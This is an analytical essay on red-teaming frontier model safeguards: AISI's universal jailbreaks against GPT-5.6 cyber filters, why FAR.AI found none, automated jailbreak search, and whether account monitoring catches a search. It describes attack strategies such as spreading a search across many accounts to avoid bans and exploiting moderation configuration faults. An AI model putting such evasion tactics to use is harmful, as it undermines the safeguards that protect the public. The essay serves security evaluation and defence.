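Davies thinks the evidence so far suggests that resistance to jailbreaks comes from targeted investment by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training against jailbreaks. When he entered the field, some people expected instead that smarter models would understand a harmful request well enough to refuse it, however someone phrased it.

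Part of his evidence comes from a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents. AISI compared each model's resistance to a selection of these attacks with its score on the GPQA science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The correlation was about 0.31, so more capable models tended to resist slightly better.

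This result is inconclusive because the competition measured the average success of attacks on agents, whereas the 40-fold figure measures the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. That time could change greatly even if average attack success changed only slightly.

The comparison between domains is better evidence because the model's general capability is the same in both cases. With a single model, the testers needed about 30 times as long for biological misuse as for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to the safeguards that companies built for that narrow category. Biology may also be easier to protect, since AISI notes that developers can block more in categories with fewer harmless uses.

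Improving a model without improving its filter can even help an attacker, because the model may then understand a language or encoding that the filter doesn't.

OpenAI's later results broadly support Davies. OpenAI reports that in a test without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and credits new training techniques. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the improvement came from training.

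### Universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6

AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. OpenAI reports in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models that AISI found them for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and developed ways to exploit them. They also did not appear to lower the model's performance on public benchmarks.

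OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak by the launch in July, but AISI expects more testing would reveal similar ones. The system card covers three models, of which Sol is the most capable. Its account of AISI's jailbreaks doesn't specify which models the testers attacked.

These results give no sign that the 40-fold rise in search time has continued, although a cyber jailbreak in 2026 isn't directly comparable with a biology jailbreak in 2025. OpenAI's figures suggest that its cyber filters are weaker than its biology filters. On deliberately difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the hazardous biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, so it missed nearly four times as large a share in cyber. OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. But a filter can block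 a lot of harmful activity and still have a weakness that an expert can find in hours.

FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict AISI's result. Several differences could explain it:

- **Access.** AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers don't have this information, and neither did FAR.AI.
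- **Search method.** AISI's experts could develop new attacks and improve them after each failure, while FAR.AI's candidates stayed fixed.
- **Timing.** FAR.AI tested Sol in the week after its launch, when OpenAI had already worked on the weaknesses that AISI had reported.
- **Task.** FAR.AI counted answers to separate requests, while some of AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks involving many steps.

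AISI and FAR.AI both tested cyber, so the domain can't explain why their results there differed. OpenAI's account of AISI's testing mentions universal jailbreaks only for cyber, so it doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find one in biology. AISI's result suggests that experts with inside information could break the safeguards quickly before launch. Neither result measures how long an expert without inside information would need.

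Results from OpenAI's own automated search show how much the measure of success matters on long tasks. The company tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerability tasks that can involve hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model initially solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI's repairs it solved none.

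A success rate of 10% would fall far short of FAR.AI's threshold or a majority rule. But a long task gives the filters many chances to intervene. If each task took 200 calls and the filters acted independently on each, the jailbreak would need to evade them on about 99% of calls to solve 10% of the tasks. The same jailbreak might therefore succeed almost every time in a test of single requests.

### Automated search and the price of expertise

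In February 2026, AISI reported that automated search can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes expert time a weaker measure of security, because software can do some of the work that previously required scarce expertise. A search that takes a person seven hours might need only a few minutes of their attention if a program does the rest. The total cost may not fall much, since the attacker still has to pay for computing and queries, but more people could run the search because they wouldn't need the expertise.

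AISI argues that even temporary safeguards can be useful. It says less protected models will eventually catch up, because the cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, but strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. If automated search makes universal jailbreaks easy to find, they will have less of it.

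Defenders reply that a long search is easy to notice. An expert who sends one query a minute for seven hours sends 420 queries, whereas a program might send many thousands, and the filters will block and record many of them. A provider that looks for patterns across requests could then ban the account before the search succeeds. The filter only has to recognise enough of the failed attempts, even if it would miss the finished jailbreak.

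An attacker can respond by spreading the search over several accounts. If a search sets off 1,000 flags and the provider bans each account after 20, the attacker needs 50 accounts. A provider that can link the accounts may be able to stop the search after the first few bans. Otherwise, each ban costs the attacker little more than the price of a new account.

### Whether monitoring catches the search

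The most direct public evidence comes from AISI's tests of the biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger during this work. By the end, developing a universal attack that evaded the whole moderation system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a malicious user attempting this and eventually lead to a ban.

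The tests didn't measure whether that conclusion is true, though it is plausible. OpenAI had switched off account bans so that AISI could work efficiently, so nobody observed whether a ban would have come before the jailbreak was complete. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of flags or how many would lead to a ban. AISI also found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A search that exploited such a fault could raise few flags or none.

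OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, it says it assesses cyber risk for whole campaigns, which can spread harmful work across sessions, accounts and products. For accounts it considers higher risk, its monitors now use more context and the model refuses more kinds of requests. These measures depend on identifying risky accounts, which is harder when an attacker keeps opening new ones.

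Queries are also harder to trace to a person when they arrive through another company's product. Businesses that use OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one user instead of the whole business. If a business doesn't do this, flags from many users may appear under one account.

False alarms limit how aggressively a provider can ban people. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10 million users are searching for a universal jailbreak, and monitoring catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 9 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is imprecise, since legitimate security research can resemble an attack, and it uses further automated review, and sometimes manual review, before acting.

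Monitoring is also much less useful against someone who obtains a finished jailbreak. The expert who broke the first system in AISI's tests in ten minutes used a public vulnerability, so had little need to search. In such cases, the developer has to find and fix the jailbreak quickly.

A developer could test the defenders' argument directly by leaving bans switched on and asking testers to develop a universal jailbreak without losing their accounts. The developer would record how many accounts the testers used, how many flags they set off and how far they got before each ban. No developer appears to have published such a test.
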